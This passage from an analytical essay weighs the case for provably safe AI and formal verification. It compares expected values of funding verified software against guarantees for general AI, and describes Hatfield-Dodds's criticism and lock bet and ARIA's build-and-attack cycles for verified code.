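| Guarantee for general AI | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Secure software | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.504 | 10 | 5 |

Both projects are worth funding on these figures. But a defender who combines the second project's probability with the first project's prize will get an expected value of 504 times the cost, which is about a hundred times too high for either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 proposal was drafted, has made a similar complaint. He says advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about current and near-future AI when arguing that it is important. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomed using AI to write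 verified software but said this was no substitute for working on AI safety.

### What experiments could settle

Hatfield-Dodds also publicly offered to bet against the approach. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) had proposed projects including a provably unpickable lock. He predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or when somebody picked it. A defender of the approach wanted to take the bet, and both thought the lock was a compact test of the whole approach. They soon had to discuss what counted as picking it, including whether a robot arm could take the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket.

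Nobody seems to have announced such a lock or a result for the bet. A working lock would be good evidence that all three parts can succeed together for a small physical object. But Hatfield-Dodds would also win if nobody tried to build one, and that would be very little evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

ARIA's cybersecurity call sets out a more informative test. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. The builders use the last week to review the results and choose a harder target. The projects can run until November 2027, and the amount of code they verify in each cycle will show how well proofs scale. If the attackers break a component, their report should show whether the specification left out an attack, an assumption about the hardware was false, or the proof checker had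 a bug, each of which would count against a different step.

For physical systems, an engineer could run a verified controller on a real grid and count how often the measurements went outside the model's limits. Harm to people can't be tested as directly. Testers might find an answer that satisfies a specification and still hurts somebody, but researchers could then write a better specification. Finding no such answer wouldn't prove that none exists.

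On present evidence, a judge could reasonably fund the software work, treat physical systems as doubtful but testable, and give a very low probability to a guarantee covering everything a general AI might say to people. Dickson hasn't shown that such a guarantee is impossible, and he mostly limits his claims to the near term. But nobody has produced a model of human behaviour that is both sound and informative, and success in cybersecurity wouldn't help produce one.

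The judge should also check the estimated benefit of the software work. ARIA values a robust solution to purely technical cyberattacks at £1 trillion a year or more. If that were right, £22 million would break even with a 1 in 45,000 chance of gaining a single year's benefit, and hardly any objection to a step in the case could matter. But the figure comes from extrapolating a 2020 estimate of the cost of all cybercrime, and most of the benefit would arrive only if companies and governments around the world replaced the software they use now. The project's value may depend more on how many of them would do so than on whether AI can find the proofs.
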